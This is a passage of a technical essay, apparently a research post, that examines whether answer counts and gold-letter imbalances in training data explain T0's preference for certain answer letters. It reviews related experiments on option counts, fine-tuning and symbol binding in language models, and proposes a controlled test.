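The sizes of CoS-E and Cosmos QA come from a list of T0's training tasks on Hugging Face. The same list shows that their letter templates apply to every question, whereas some templates for other datasets skip a few. The sizes of QuAIL and Social IQa are less certain, but errors in them would have little effect on the letters' shares. D's share would rise to 19.2% if QuAIL were twice as large and fall to 15.8% if Social IQa were twice as large. E's share would stay at about 2% in both cases.

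As in the invented mixture in the first section, changing the sizes of the datasets could not make the counts of A, B and C differ, because every dataset with letter targets has at least three options. The two-option datasets, QuaRel and QuaRTz, could have put A and B ahead of C, but neither has letters as targets.

The second claim is therefore partly right. Answer counts do make D and especially E less common than the other letters, and Strobelt and colleagues were right to expect A, B and C to be frequent. But these counts don't make C more common than A or B, and C was the only one of the three that stood out in their test.

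### Would T0 ignore the number of options?

These shares can affect T0's answers to four-option questions only if T0 uses them when the prompt shows A to D. The training data discouraged this, because Cosmos QA and QuAIL supply 152,278 four-option letter targets, about 62% of the total, and none of them is an E.

The training objective also rewards a model for noticing how many options there are. T0 learned by maximum likelihood, which means that for each target the model pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that target. Consider a model that knows nothing about the content of the questions and always guesses according to the overall letter shares. With natural logarithms, its average penalty is

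−(3 × 0.266 × log 0.266 + 0.179 × log 0.179 + 0.024 × log 0.024) ≈ 1.454.

A model that also knows nothing about the content, but spreads its guesses evenly over the letters on offer, pays log 3, log 4 or log 5, depending on the question. Three-option questions supply 25.8% of the letter targets, four-option questions 62.2% and five-option questions 11.9%, so its average penalty is

0.258 × log 3 + 0.622 × log 4 + 0.119 × log 5 ≈ 1.339.

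The reduction of 0.115 is modest, but a model can achieve it without understanding the questions. The input shows which letters are available, so the model only has to avoid the others. T0 probably learned to do this, at least in part.

T0 may still have learned this imperfectly, especially in the 3-billion-parameter version. The letter templates were also a small part of its training. Quora Question Pairs alone had almost nine times the weight of all 14 combined. So suppose T0's prior on a four-option question is a blend of the overall shares and an even split over A to D.

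| Weight on the overall shares | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uses the options fully) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 (ignores the options) | 26.6% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 17.9% | 2.4% |

A, B and C are level in every row, and E is never above 2.4%. Answer counts therefore can't explain the preference for C, even if T0 completely ignored the number of options.

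### What the counts predict for RACE

The clearest prediction is a shortage of D answers. In the bottom row of the table, the prior for A, B or C is 1.48 times as high as the prior for D. If a model multiplies this prior by the support each option gets from its content, it will wrongly reject a correct D only when the content favours D by a factor of less than 1.48. This would mostly affect questions on which the model is nearly undecided. Strobelt and colleagues don't mention a shortage of D answers.

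They do report that C was always the second most frequent prediction when another letter was correct. The counts make this only slightly less surprising. Suppose that A is correct. With the prior in the bottom row, B and C attract equal numbers of wrong answers on average and D attracts fewer, so C has at most a one-in-two chance of attracting the most, leaving ties aside. The same is true when B is correct. When D is correct, A, B and C are level and C's chance is one in three. The probability that C comes first among the wrong letters in all three cases is at most

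1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12,

or about 8%. For a model with no letter preference, the corresponding figure was 1/27, or about 4%. The pattern is therefore at most 2.25 times as likely with this prior as without it. The prior would also make the same pattern equally likely for A and for B, so it gives no reason to expect C in particular.

Whether the answer counts fit T0-3B's behaviour on E depends on how strongly it favoured E. If T0's prior matched the overall shares, it would rate E about 11 times less probable than A, B or C and 7.5 times less probable than D. E would then usually rank fifth among the letters, which would be enough to put it in PromptIDE's top-five list. But if E regularly ranked above letters that were offered as options, the counts predict the opposite of what happened.

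A more modest version of the argument fits the training data well. T0's multiple-choice templates have only the letters A to E as targets, so when a prompt lists A to D, E is the only unlisted letter that T0 was trained to give as an answer. CoS-E may have taught T0 that E is a possible answer, which could explain why E appeared in the list rather than F or Z. However, E is also the next letter after D, and T0's underlying model had already been trained on a vast amount of web text. Most explanations would predict an E in fifth place.

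### Replies open to a defender

#### Uneven gold letters

The calculation assumes that the correct answers in each dataset are spread evenly across the letters, and they may not be. If C is correct unusually often in Cosmos QA or QuAIL, T0 could have learned to favour it from those datasets. Unlike the argument from answer counts, this explanation doesn't require T0 to ignore the number of options, because a model that takes that number into account could still learn that C is the most common answer to four-option questions.

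The imbalance would have to be fairly large to give C a clear lead. Suppose C were correct for 30% of Cosmos QA questions instead of 25%, and the other three letters split the rest equally. C's share of all letter targets would rise to 28.6%, compared with 25.9% each for A and B. For C to be a third more common than A or B, it would have to be correct for about 35% of the questions in both Cosmos QA and QuAIL. Datasets can be almost that uneven, as Mariya's medical questions were.

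If the gold letters are known, the formula can multiply n × t by the share of the dataset's questions for which the letter is correct, instead of dividing it by the answer count. BigScience has released the prompted examples it used to train T0, so a researcher could count the correct letters directly. Strobelt and colleagues' phrase "potential class imbalances" would cover an excess of C among the correct letters. But the cause of the bias would then be how often each letter is correct, and the number of options per question would have little effect.

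#### The C in WIQA

WIQA doesn't supply extra Cs, because its three answers are approximately balanced. C always means "no effect" there, and a dataset could easily contain many questions with that answer. Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019) built *WIQA* from crowdworkers' diagrams of causes and effects, and created the "no effect" questions using irrelevant changes from other paragraphs. They then selected a subset of the questions to balance the answers.

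Of the 29,808 questions in the training set, 9,936 have the answer "no effect", which is exactly a third. The rest are split between two answers that Tandon and colleagues call "correct" and "opposite". They report that "correct" is the most frequent label in the training set, so it is slightly more common than "no effect". For WIQA, at least, the assumption of an even spread is almost exactly right for C, and the dataset can't have given C a lead.

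#### A prompt that resembles the five-option templates

T0 might identify the type of question from its wording and apply the letter frequencies of the most similar training examples. If it matched the RACE prompt to CoS-E, E would become a plausible answer. E's small share of the letter targets overall (2.4%) would then not be a problem, because E makes up 20% of the CoS-E targets if the answers are spread evenly across the five letters.

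However, RACE looks much more like Cosmos QA and QuAIL, which are also in the mixture, than like CoS-E. Questions in all three come with a passage. The letter templates for Cosmos QA and QuAIL give the passage, the question and four lettered options, which is close to the usual RACE format. The CoS-E templates give a question and five options but no passage. If T0 treats a question like the training questions it most resembles, it should mostly treat RACE questions like those in Cosmos QA and QuAIL, where E is never correct.

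Even a perfect resemblance to CoS-E would explain only half of the finding. E would rise to 20%, the same as the other letters, but no higher, and C would still have no advantage over A and B. To explain both letters this way, a defender would have to attribute E's frequency to the five-option format and C's to an uneven distribution of correct answers. Both explanations could be true, but the second doesn't depend on answer counts.

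#### E as a sign that no option fits

The training data offer little support for the possibility that T0-3B's E meant that none of the four options was right, as the volunteer's "C.14" did. In the appendix, the example question for Cosmos QA has "None of the above choices" as option A, and the one for QuAIL has "not enough information" as its first option. In such questions, the answer that no other option fits has an ordinary letter from A to D. Nothing in the templates links E with a missing answer, since in CoS-E it labels the fifth option.

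### A prediction for T0+

Applying the same arithmetic to T0+ shows more precisely what a comparison with T0 would test. T0+ was also trained on RACE, which has three letter templates for its middle-school questions and three for its high-school questions. These add roughly as many letter targets as T0's five datasets have together, all from four-option questions. If correct answers are spread evenly, E's share falls from 2.4% in T0 to a little over 1% in T0+, and D's rises from about 18% to between 21% and 22%. A, B and C remain equal to one another, at just under 26% each in T0+.

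If overall letter frequencies shape the answers, T0+ should avoid D less than T0 does and give E about half the probability that T0 does. A fair test would use four-option questions from a dataset that neither model saw in training, such as MMLU, because T0+ was trained on RACE. If T0 favoured C on those questions and T0+ did not, the answer counts couldn't be the reason, because they predict no preference for C over A and B in either model.

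## Experiments that change the number of options in training

Training copies of the same model on one set of questions, with a different number of options for each copy, is a cleaner test than comparing T0 with T0+. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, although they wanted to improve how models learn to reason, not to find the source of letter preferences.

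### The same questions with two to ten options

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. Removing duplicates and questions with fewer than ten options left 9,417, split into 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. The versions with two, four, six and eight options kept the correct answer and a random selection of the wrong ones.

The experiments used reinforcement learning to train the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, each with reasoning and a final choice. A response earned a reward of 1 if its choice was correct and 0 otherwise, and training made the responses with higher rewards more probable. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on each version of the test. "Mixed" means that the training questions were split equally among five answer counts.

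| Model and options in training | Test: 2 | Test: 4 | Test: 6 | Test: 8 | Test: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2 | 80.27% | 67.82% | 60.50% | 54.28% | 52.44% |
| Llama, 4 | 79.95% | 69.96% | 63.79% | 57.40% | 56.19% |
| Llama, 6 | 79.57% | 69.58% | 64.07% | 59.21% | 57.87% |
| Llama, 8 | 76.76% | 69.65% | 63.93% | 60.92% | 58.17% |
| Llama, 10 | 76.98% | 69.79% | 63.32% | 60.19% | 58.61% |
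| Llama, mixed | 80.01% | 70.21% | 62.86% | 59.46% | 57.56% |
| Qwen2, 2 | 77.61% | 64.19% | 56.34% | 49.50% | 46.66% |
| Qwen2, 4 | 72.15% | 65.15% | 58.22% | 51.92% | 48.57% |
| Qwen2, 6 | 71.17% | 64.36% | 57.49% | 52.71% | 49.68% |
| Qwen2, 8 | 67.68% | 61.59% | 56.34% | 52.13% | 48.37% |
| Qwen2, 10 | 68.68% | 63.67% | 57.82% | 53.50% | 50.07% |
| Qwen2, mixed | 71.29% | 64.57% | 56.99% | 51.94% | 49.01% |

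Excluding the mixed runs, Llama always did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options. Some of these leads are tiny, such as the 0.14 points, or about two questions, on the six-option test. The differences between the extremes are much larger than chance would produce, since the standard error of each score is at most about 1.3 points.

Qwen2 follows the pattern less closely. Training on four options gave the best score on the six-option test, and training on ten gave the best score on the eight-option test. The version trained on eight options did worse than the version trained on ten in every test, including the eight-option test. There is no obvious reason for this, so it may reflect variation between training runs.

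Guo and colleagues conclude that training on too few options is generally worse than training on too many, though this depends on the model. They base this on standardised scores, which divide each difference by the spread of scores on that test. In plain accuracy, Qwen2 lost more from training on too many options. Its accuracy fell by 8.9 points on the two-option test when it was trained on ten options, and by 3.4 points on the ten-option test when it was trained on two.

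They repeated the two extreme cases, training on two options and training on ten, with Qwen2.5-14B. Before training, it scored 81.88% with two options and 62.63% with ten. Training on two options raised these scores to 86.13% and 62.92%, while training on ten raised them to 83.79% and 67.94%. Training on a different number of options than the test used therefore helped this model less, but didn't leave it worse than before.

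### Why the accuracy figures don't settle the matter

Changing the number of options changes more than the available letters. With fewer options, a model that reasons badly is more likely to pick the correct answer anyway and earn a reward for it. Guo and colleagues write the probability of this as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the chance of a correct choice when the model follows its flawed preferences instead. If the model only guesses, the probability is 50% with two options and 10% with ten. In a sample of 400 pairs of responses, the share that earned a reward despite flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten.

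The choice of wrong options also affects scores. In another experiment, every training question had two options, but the researchers varied which wrong option they kept. Qwen2 scored 46.98% on the ten-option test after training with the wrong option it had chosen most often, and 39.87% after training with the one it had chosen least often. For Llama, the scores were 53.22% and 49.36%. Qwen2's 7.1-point difference is about twice the difference it showed between training on two random options and training on ten.

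*MedZERO* (2026) describes a medical training system in which the model being trained never received the answer options, so their number could affect the training signal but not the model's letter bias. Average scores with four, six and ten options were all between 36.87% and 37.40%. This is consistent with the idea that a mismatch matters only when the model receives the options, but the system also kept fewer than half as many training questions with ten options as with four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options.

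### Which letters the models chose

An appendix to the study by Guo and colleagues has more direct evidence. They rearranged the ten-option test questions so that each letter from A to J was correct equally often. They then sampled eight answers to each question from each model and counted how often each letter was chosen.

Both Llama and Qwen2 chose A and B too often after training on two-option questions, but spread their answers almost evenly after training on ten-option questions. The untrained models were in between, so it seems they were already biased towards the early letters, and two-option training strengthened this bias while ten-option training weakened it.

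This is good evidence that answer counts in training can change which letters a model chooses. The correct answers in the test were spread evenly across the letters, so they can't explain the excess of A and B. Chance is also unlikely to explain a clear pattern, because the standard error of a letter's share would be only about 0.8 points even if a model gave the same answer all eight times. However, the researchers plotted the shares without printing the numbers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A and B were also always the first two options, so the models may have learned to prefer early positions rather than the letters.

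Two-option training could reinforce only A and B, because an answer of C or any later letter could never earn a reward. This probably explains why the models still favored A and B to some extent when the prompt listed ten letters. The argument from answer counts holds only if T0 similarly relied on overall letter frequencies, even though its prompts showed which letters were available.

#### Mixed answer counts

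T0's training also mixed answer counts, so the mixed runs are a closer comparison. If correct answers were spread evenly across the letters within each answer count, A and B would each be correct for 22.8% of the mixed training questions, and I and J for 2% each. A model that relied on these overall shares would favour A over J by more than eleven to one, which would badly hurt its accuracy on ten-option questions.

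That doesn't seem to have happened. On the ten-option test, the mixed runs scored only about one point lower than the runs trained entirely on ten options, and clearly higher than the runs trained on two options. The models had probably learned to take the number of options into account, and T0's training would have encouraged T0 to do the same. This is an inference from accuracy, since Guo and colleagues did not report which letters the mixed versions chose.

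Llama averaged 66.02% across all five tests with mixed training, almost the same as with the best single answer count (66.06%, with six options). Qwen2 averaged 58.76% with mixed training and 59.20% with its best single count. On the two-option test, however, Qwen2 scored 6.3 points lower with mixed training than when trained only on two options.

#### Adding options back

In another experiment, the researchers cut the training questions to two or four options and then had a language model write new wrong options to bring the total back to ten. These are the results on the ten-option test:

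| Training questions | Llama | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Two, expanded to ten by the model itself | 56.12% | 50.71% |
| Two, expanded to ten by GPT-OSS-120B | 56.26% | 50.88% |
| Four options | 56.19% | 48.57% |
| Four, expanded to ten by the model itself | 56.72% | 50.60% |
| Ten original options | 58.61% | 50.07% |

Adding options to the two-option questions recovered everything Qwen2 had lost and about 60% of what Llama had lost. Options from a much larger model worked hardly better than the model's own, so the gain probably didn't come from new knowledge in the added options. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to matching the test's format.

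The researchers don't specify where the correct answers ended up in the expanded lists, so it is unclear whether letters contributed to the gain. If they reshuffled the lists, C to J became possible correct answers again. If they only added options at the end, A and B were still the only letters that could earn a reward, and the gain must have had another cause, such as fewer lucky guesses.

### How much of this applies to T0

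These results make the 2022 suggestion more plausible in general, but they don't explain T0-3B's particular answers. Training on two options produced a bias towards the letters that were available in every training question. In T0's case those letters are A, B and C, all equally common, so the same mechanism would lead T0 to neglect D and E. It would not make T0 prefer C to A and B, or move E up the ranking.

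An excess of E would require the opposite carry-over, in which a model trained on long lists names a late letter when the list is short. Guo and colleagues trained models on ten options but did not report how often these models answered E to J on four-option questions. Such answers were probably uncommon for Llama, which scored 69.79% on the four-option test after training on ten options and 69.96% after training on four. They could have been more common for Qwen2 on two-option questions. The version trained on ten options got 31% of those questions wrong, and some of its wrong answers may have been letters that were not offered.

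An older result suggests that even models that can't answer a question may stick to the usual letters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes a test in which models only had to find the option that matched a given token. The smaller versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla couldn't do it. Their average penalty (−log p) was log 4, the same as for a model that guesses evenly among A to D and gives E no probability. But every question in the test had four options, so the result doesn't show that these models would have adjusted to a different number.

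The models that Guo and colleagues trained also reasoned before answering, while T0-3B did not. Reasoning usually weakens selection bias. When Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, the gap between the best and worst placements of the correct answer fell by about two thirds for Qwen3-1.7B and four fifths for DeepSeek-V4, but did not change for GPT-5.2. Any bias learned in training could therefore have affected T0-3B more.

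### Supervised fine-tuning

T0 learned from target answers, not rewards, so experiments with supervised fine-tuning match its training more closely. None of these experiments appears to have varied the number of options and then counted the letters the model chose. *Enhancing Event Causality Identification with Rationale and Structure-Aware Causal Question Answering* (2024) comes close. It varied the number of options when training a model to identify causes of events, but it reports only task performance. Other studies changed or measured the letters of the correct answers instead.

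#### Small imbalances in the gold letters

In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024), Xue, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on the 99,842 training questions of MMLU. In one version, the training target was only the correct option's letter, and in another it was the letter followed by the option's text. They then tested the models with all the correct answers moved to the same letter, and repeated this for each letter.

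| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold letters in training | 22.2% | 25.8% | 26.9% | 25.1% |
| Accuracy of 7B, trained on letters | 65.7% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| Accuracy of 7B, trained on letters and text | 48.9% | 47.7% | 58.3% | 57.2% |
| Accuracy of 13B, trained on letters | 54.8% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 61.5% |
| Accuracy of 13B, trained on letters and text | 50.2% | 56.6% | 56.7% | 68.7% |

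The models' letter preferences don't match how often each letter was correct in the training data. When trained to give only the letter, the 7B model was most accurate with the correct answers at A, the letter that was least often correct in training. The 13B model, trained on the same questions, had almost the opposite pattern. Adding the option's text to the training target lowered the 7B model's accuracy at A by 17 points, although the correct letters were unchanged. Differences in the number of options can't explain these preferences either, because every question had four.

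Xue and colleagues still suspect that the uneven distribution of correct letters contributed, because the bias was smaller after training on CommonsenseQA, where each of the five letters is correct 19% to 21% of the time. They measured bias as the average change in accuracy when they moved all correct answers to one letter. For the versions trained only on letters, the change on MMLU was 7.7 points for the 7B model and 3.8 points for the 13B model, compared with 1.3 and 2.8 on CommonsenseQA. But the two datasets also differ in subject, size and number of options. The models also answered about 80% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly but less than 60% of MMLU questions, and more accurate models tend to have fewer unstable answers for a letter preference to influence.

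Shuffling the training options is a better test. When the researchers trained on questions with randomly shuffled options, without increasing the amount of data, the bias fell considerably. In a second test with the 7B model, they added a shuffled copy of each question, and the average change on MMLU was 2.7 points, compared with 7.7 for ordinary training on letters, though they don't specify whether the shuffled run also used only the letter as its target.

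They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the training data. This seems right, but the small imbalance in gold letters is probably not the main reason. Shuffling also shows the model that any content can go with any letter, and it removes any accidental correlation between the two.

Balanced gold letters don't guarantee an unbiased model. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (2022) reports bias in models fine-tuned on datasets whose correct answers are spread almost evenly across the options. In one of these datasets, Social IQa, the first option is correct 33.4% of the time, the second 33.6% and the third 33.0%. Social IQa also supplied some of T0's letter targets, and if those had a similar spread, they gave C no advantage.

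#### Larger imbalances and longer lists

Extreme imbalances in answer position can have a strong effect. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) studied models that answer a question by marking the answer in a passage. When the answers in the training data were concentrated in one part of the passage, the models learned to pick answers from that part. BERT, an early language model, scored 37.48% after such training and 81.64% with a correction for the distribution of answer positions. The study concerned positions in a text rather than answer letters, but it shows that supervised training can teach a model where answers usually are.

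A fixed answer count doesn't always have this effect. *Making Large Vision Language Models to be Good Few-shot Learners* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned to classify images using lists of five candidates. When tested with three, five or seven candidates, it spread its answers evenly over the list, while the model without fine-tuning was strongly biased. A model that had only learned to choose among five places should rarely have chosen the sixth or seventh. The researchers again measured places in the list and did not test letters separately.

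Fine-tuning can also appear to change a letter preference when it mainly teaches a model to answer in the right format. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on up to 1,514 four-option questions for the US bar exam. Both models favoured certain letters before training, and fine-tuning reduced this preference. But 42.7% of Llama 2's responses and 30.5% of Llama 3's were malformed before training, and these rates fell below 5% after 20 examples from each area of law. The letter counts before and after training may therefore cover quite different sets of questions.

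### An experiment that would decide the matter

An experiment can separate the effect of the number of options from the effect of how often each letter is correct by changing one while holding the other constant. For example, researchers could make four training versions of a set of questions that each have at least five options. In two versions, half the questions would have four options and half would have five. In the other two, every question would have five. Within each pair, E would be correct for 10% of the questions in one version and 20% in the other, with A to D sharing the rest equally.

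The table shows how often a model would answer E if it knew nothing about the content and chose letters according to their frequencies, either overall or in questions with the same number of options.

| Training version | Four-option test: overall | Four-option test: same count | Five-option test: overall | Five-option test: same count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four and five options, E correct for 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
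| Four and five options, E correct for 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Five options, E correct for 10% | 10% | no examples | 10% | 10% |
| Five options, E correct for 20% | 20% | no examples | 20% | 20% |

If only overall letter frequencies matter, versions in which E is correct equally often should produce the same results. If the results differ, the number of options has a separate effect. The five-option versions are also the most likely to make the model answer E when a question offers only A to D, because they never show it a list that stops at D.

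None of these versions makes C the correct answer more often than A or B. A fifth version should keep the mixture of four-option and five-option questions but make C correct more often, for example in 35% of questions. If the model favours C only after this training, the preference comes from how often C is correct in the training data. If it favours C in all five versions, the preference probably comes from the original model or the prompt.

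Several details would matter:

- **Training method.** The target should be a single letter, as in T0's letter templates, and the starting point should be a model without instruction tuning. The researchers should test that model first to see which letters it already favours.
- **Questions.** The four-option and five-option forms of a question should differ by just one wrong option. Questions whose options refer to each other's positions need to be left out. *VideoJev* (2026), which describes a video model trained with shuffled options, kept such questions in their original order so that they would still make sense.
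- **Gold letters.** A table should show how often each letter is correct for each answer count, since an overall total can hide large differences. In survey data used for fine-tuning, *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that the second answer was the target for 68% of two-option questions, while the four-option questions were fairly balanced.
- **Outcome.** The main result should be the letters chosen, not accuracy. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) reports that accuracy on 981 questions fell from 93.7% to 83.1% when the number of options rose from five to ten. Of the 115 answers that went from right to wrong, 102 were newly added options and only two were invalid.

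The test questions should come from a dataset outside the training mixture. The experiment should vary letters and positions separately and record when a model answers with a letter that was not offered. Finding no E answers in 3,000 four-option questions would put the true rate below about 0.1%. Repeating the experiment with labels that are about equally common in English, as in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, would also help, because models may favor A for being common in ordinary text.

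Each version needs several training runs, since random variation between runs can be large. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured other kinds of bias in models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In one case, three such models scored 0.04, 0.35 and 0.02 for favouring one's own group. Five runs of each version would make 25, which is practical for small models. Fernandes and colleagues needed only one graphics card for each of their fine-tuned models.

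## Other explanations of letter and position bias

If a model favoured C after all five versions of that training, neither the answer counts nor the gold letters could be the reason. Researchers have suggested other causes, including the habits of people who write exams, the frequency of letters in ordinary text, and models' difficulty connecting a letter with the option it labels. Any of these could bias a model that saw only four-option questions in training.

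### Where test writers put the correct answer

People who write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2001), in *Guess Where*, found that in single questions, both test writers and test takers prefer middle positions to outer ones by up to three or four to one. In a four-option test, a ratio of three to one would put 37.5% of the correct answers at each of B and C, and 12.5% at each of A and D. A model trained on many such questions and their answers could learn to favour B and C.

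Published exams usually don't have this pattern, because test makers balance their answer keys. *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) compared the answer keys of ten real SATs, a US college entrance exam, with 100,000 simulated random keys. In nine of the ten, the split between middle and outer positions was closer to even than in a typical random key. The correct answer was in the same position as in the previous question 16% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

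So models learn a preference for the middle from exam text only if it comes from question banks that nobody has balanced. Common training sets look more like the published exams. Li and Gao report that in the training questions of the harder ARC science set, A is correct 20.8% of the time, B 26.2%, C 25.7% and D 25.3%. B and C together make up 52%, compared with 53% in the MMLU training questions that Xue and colleagues used. A is the least common correct letter in both sets, so these sets can't explain why many models favour A.

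Test writers' habit of putting the correct answer in the middle also doesn't favour C alone. The middle options are B when there are three options, B and C when there are four, and B, C and D when there are five. Across a mix of these question lengths, B should gain at least as much as C, unless writers strongly prefer the exact centre of a five-option list.

Few models show the pattern that training on unbalanced answer keys would produce. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that on four-option questions, the ChatGPT and LLaMA models chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last and also leaned towards the third. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose middle positions relatively often when there were five options, but a fixed preference for the letters C and D would fit both of its results equally well.

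Zheng and colleagues considered whether the bias arises because some answers, such as C, are more frequent in training data. They found no consistent preference among the four LLaMA models, which had the same training data and differed in size. They suspect a complex interaction between the training data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings. The data may still matter, but how often each letter is correct in it isn't enough to predict which letter a model will favour. This is an objection to explanations based on answer counts as well as those based on uneven keys.

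Questions written by language models may also have uneven answer keys. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* reports that LLaMA models most often put the correct answer at A when writing text-based or image-based questions, while Gemini models favoured B and C. Developers who train on such questions without shuffling the options could give new models the same biases. That can't have happened to T0, which came out in 2021, before any of these models existed.

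### Letters that are common in ordinary text

Language models also learn how common each token is in general text. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 to sort texts into 14 topics that were equally common in the test. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topic names, a name's frequency on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it. This estimate is rough because there are so few names (95% interval about 0.2 to 0.9).

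They called this common-token bias. They also found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt's solved examples (majority-label bias) or near the end of them (recency bias). When the prompt contained four solved fact questions, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four example answers, compared with 24.7% of the correct answers. GPT-3 favoured the most recent answer, whereas it would have avoided repeating it if it had learned the patterns in SAT answer keys. However, these were not lettered questions.

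Common-token bias predicts a preference for the answer letter A, which is also an English word. E is the most common letter in English spelling, but this adds little to its frequency as a separate token, because models process text as tokens, most of which are whole words or pieces of words.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, the study in which small models favoured I when it replaced B. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. Every model chose A more often than an even split would give, and the excess was largest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The preference remained when A was no longer always the first label.

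Later tests show that frequency can't be the whole story:

- *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) describes an attempt to correct a model's preference among labels by measuring it on random English words. This left much of the bias in place on a hate-speech test, while measuring it on words from the test's own subject worked better. A label's overall frequency is the same whatever the subject, so it can't explain the difference.
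- *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-or-no questions and a strong lean towards option 1 when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. On four-option questions, the models' choices were fairly even.
- *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean heavily towards "yes" and others heavily towards "no". If the frequency of these words in English decided the matter, most models should lean the same way.
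- In the Ukrainian legal test that replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that the bias depended mainly on position and only secondarily on the tokens. If it came only from the tokens, it should have changed when they did.

Token frequency is therefore a plausible reason for small models to favour A. It gives T0-3B no reason to prefer C to A.

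### Trouble linking a letter to its option

To answer with a letter, a model has to work out which option is correct and which letter goes with it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* calls the second ability symbol binding. GPT-3 answered A when the options were A. pizza, B. lollipop and C. French beans, and it still answered A after pizza and French beans were swapped.

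They measured binding by asking each question with its options in every possible order and counting how often the model chose its most frequent option. A model that always chooses the same option scores 100%. With four options, a model that always chooses the same letter scores 25%, because each option carries that letter in a quarter of the orders. Picking a letter at random each time would score about 35%, because one option would be chosen more often than the others by chance. GPT-2 scored close to 25%, which suggests that it mostly chose the same letter.

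Lack of knowledge was only part of GPT-3's problem. The table shows accuracy on a science test for GPT-3 and two models that OpenAI made by training it further, one on instructions and one on code. The middle column uses the best of three methods for scoring each option's text separately.

| Model | Option texts scored separately | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| Instruct | 58.4% | 77.4% |
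| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Instruct was hardly better than GPT-3 when the researchers scored the option texts, but it was 36 points better when the models answered with letters. GPT-3 could evidently identify some correct answers by their text but not by their letters.

#### Why the bias should grow with uncertainty

Suppose a model gives each letter a score

s = β · c + a,

where c is the support for the option's content, a is the model's preference for the letter, and β measures how well the model links the two. If β is 1, the content counts in full. If β is 0, the model's knowledge never reaches the letters, and the preferred letter always wins.

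In this example, the model's letter prior is twice as high for C as for each other letter, and the correct answer is B. The table shows the odds of B against C, with the model's answer in brackets.

| Support for B over C from content alone | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 10 (B) | 2.2 (B) | 0.91 (C) |
| 3 to 1 | 1.5 (B) | 0.87 (C) | 0.62 (C) |
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.75 (C) | 0.61 (C) | 0.54 (C) |

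With full binding, the preference for C changes the answer only on the hardest question, where the content favours B only slightly. It changes the answer even on the question where the model strongly favours B when the binding is weakest.

Tests support the link between the bias and a model's uncertainty. *Order Matters*, Megagon Labs' summary of its tests of GPT-4 and other models, reports that models were more sensitive to the order of the options on benchmarks where they made more errors. Even on a benchmark where GPT-4's accuracy exceeded 90%, its score varied by 13.1 points between the most and least favourable orders. Difficulty alone doesn't account for the link, because the near-ties that Ok and colleagues linked to flips predicted flips even among questions that a model got wrong in every order.

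These results don't show that weak binding is the cause, because any letter prior matters more when the content provides little evidence for any answer. A more distinctive prediction of weak binding is that a model should show the bias even on questions it can otherwise answer correctly, as GPT-3 does. Weak binding alone doesn't predict which letter a model will favor, so the preference needs another source, such as token frequency.

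#### How newer models make the link

More recent studies have looked inside models to see how they get from an option to its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes the task as predicting the answer phrase and then mapping it to its symbol. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt looked for these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026). They used school-science questions to train probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting a piece of information in a model's internal activity. They then shuffled the letters without moving the options.

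Right after the last option, the probes could detect the winning option's position but not the letter the model would give. Near the end of the prompt, they could detect the letter but no longer the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and look up its letter later.

Wong and colleagues also copied the activity that the probes had used from one prompt into another. This had almost no effect on the answer until they copied it at the open bracket just before the letter, so information that a probe can read before that point doesn't necessarily control the answer.

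This sequence suggests that a preference for a position could affect the choice of an option, and a preference for a letter could affect the later lookup. But Wong and colleagues did not test for either bias, and in another of their results, letters seem to matter before the final lookup. When they copied a signal for whether an option was correct from one prompt to another, it had a large effect if they moved it to the option with the same letter, but almost none if they moved it to the option with the same content.

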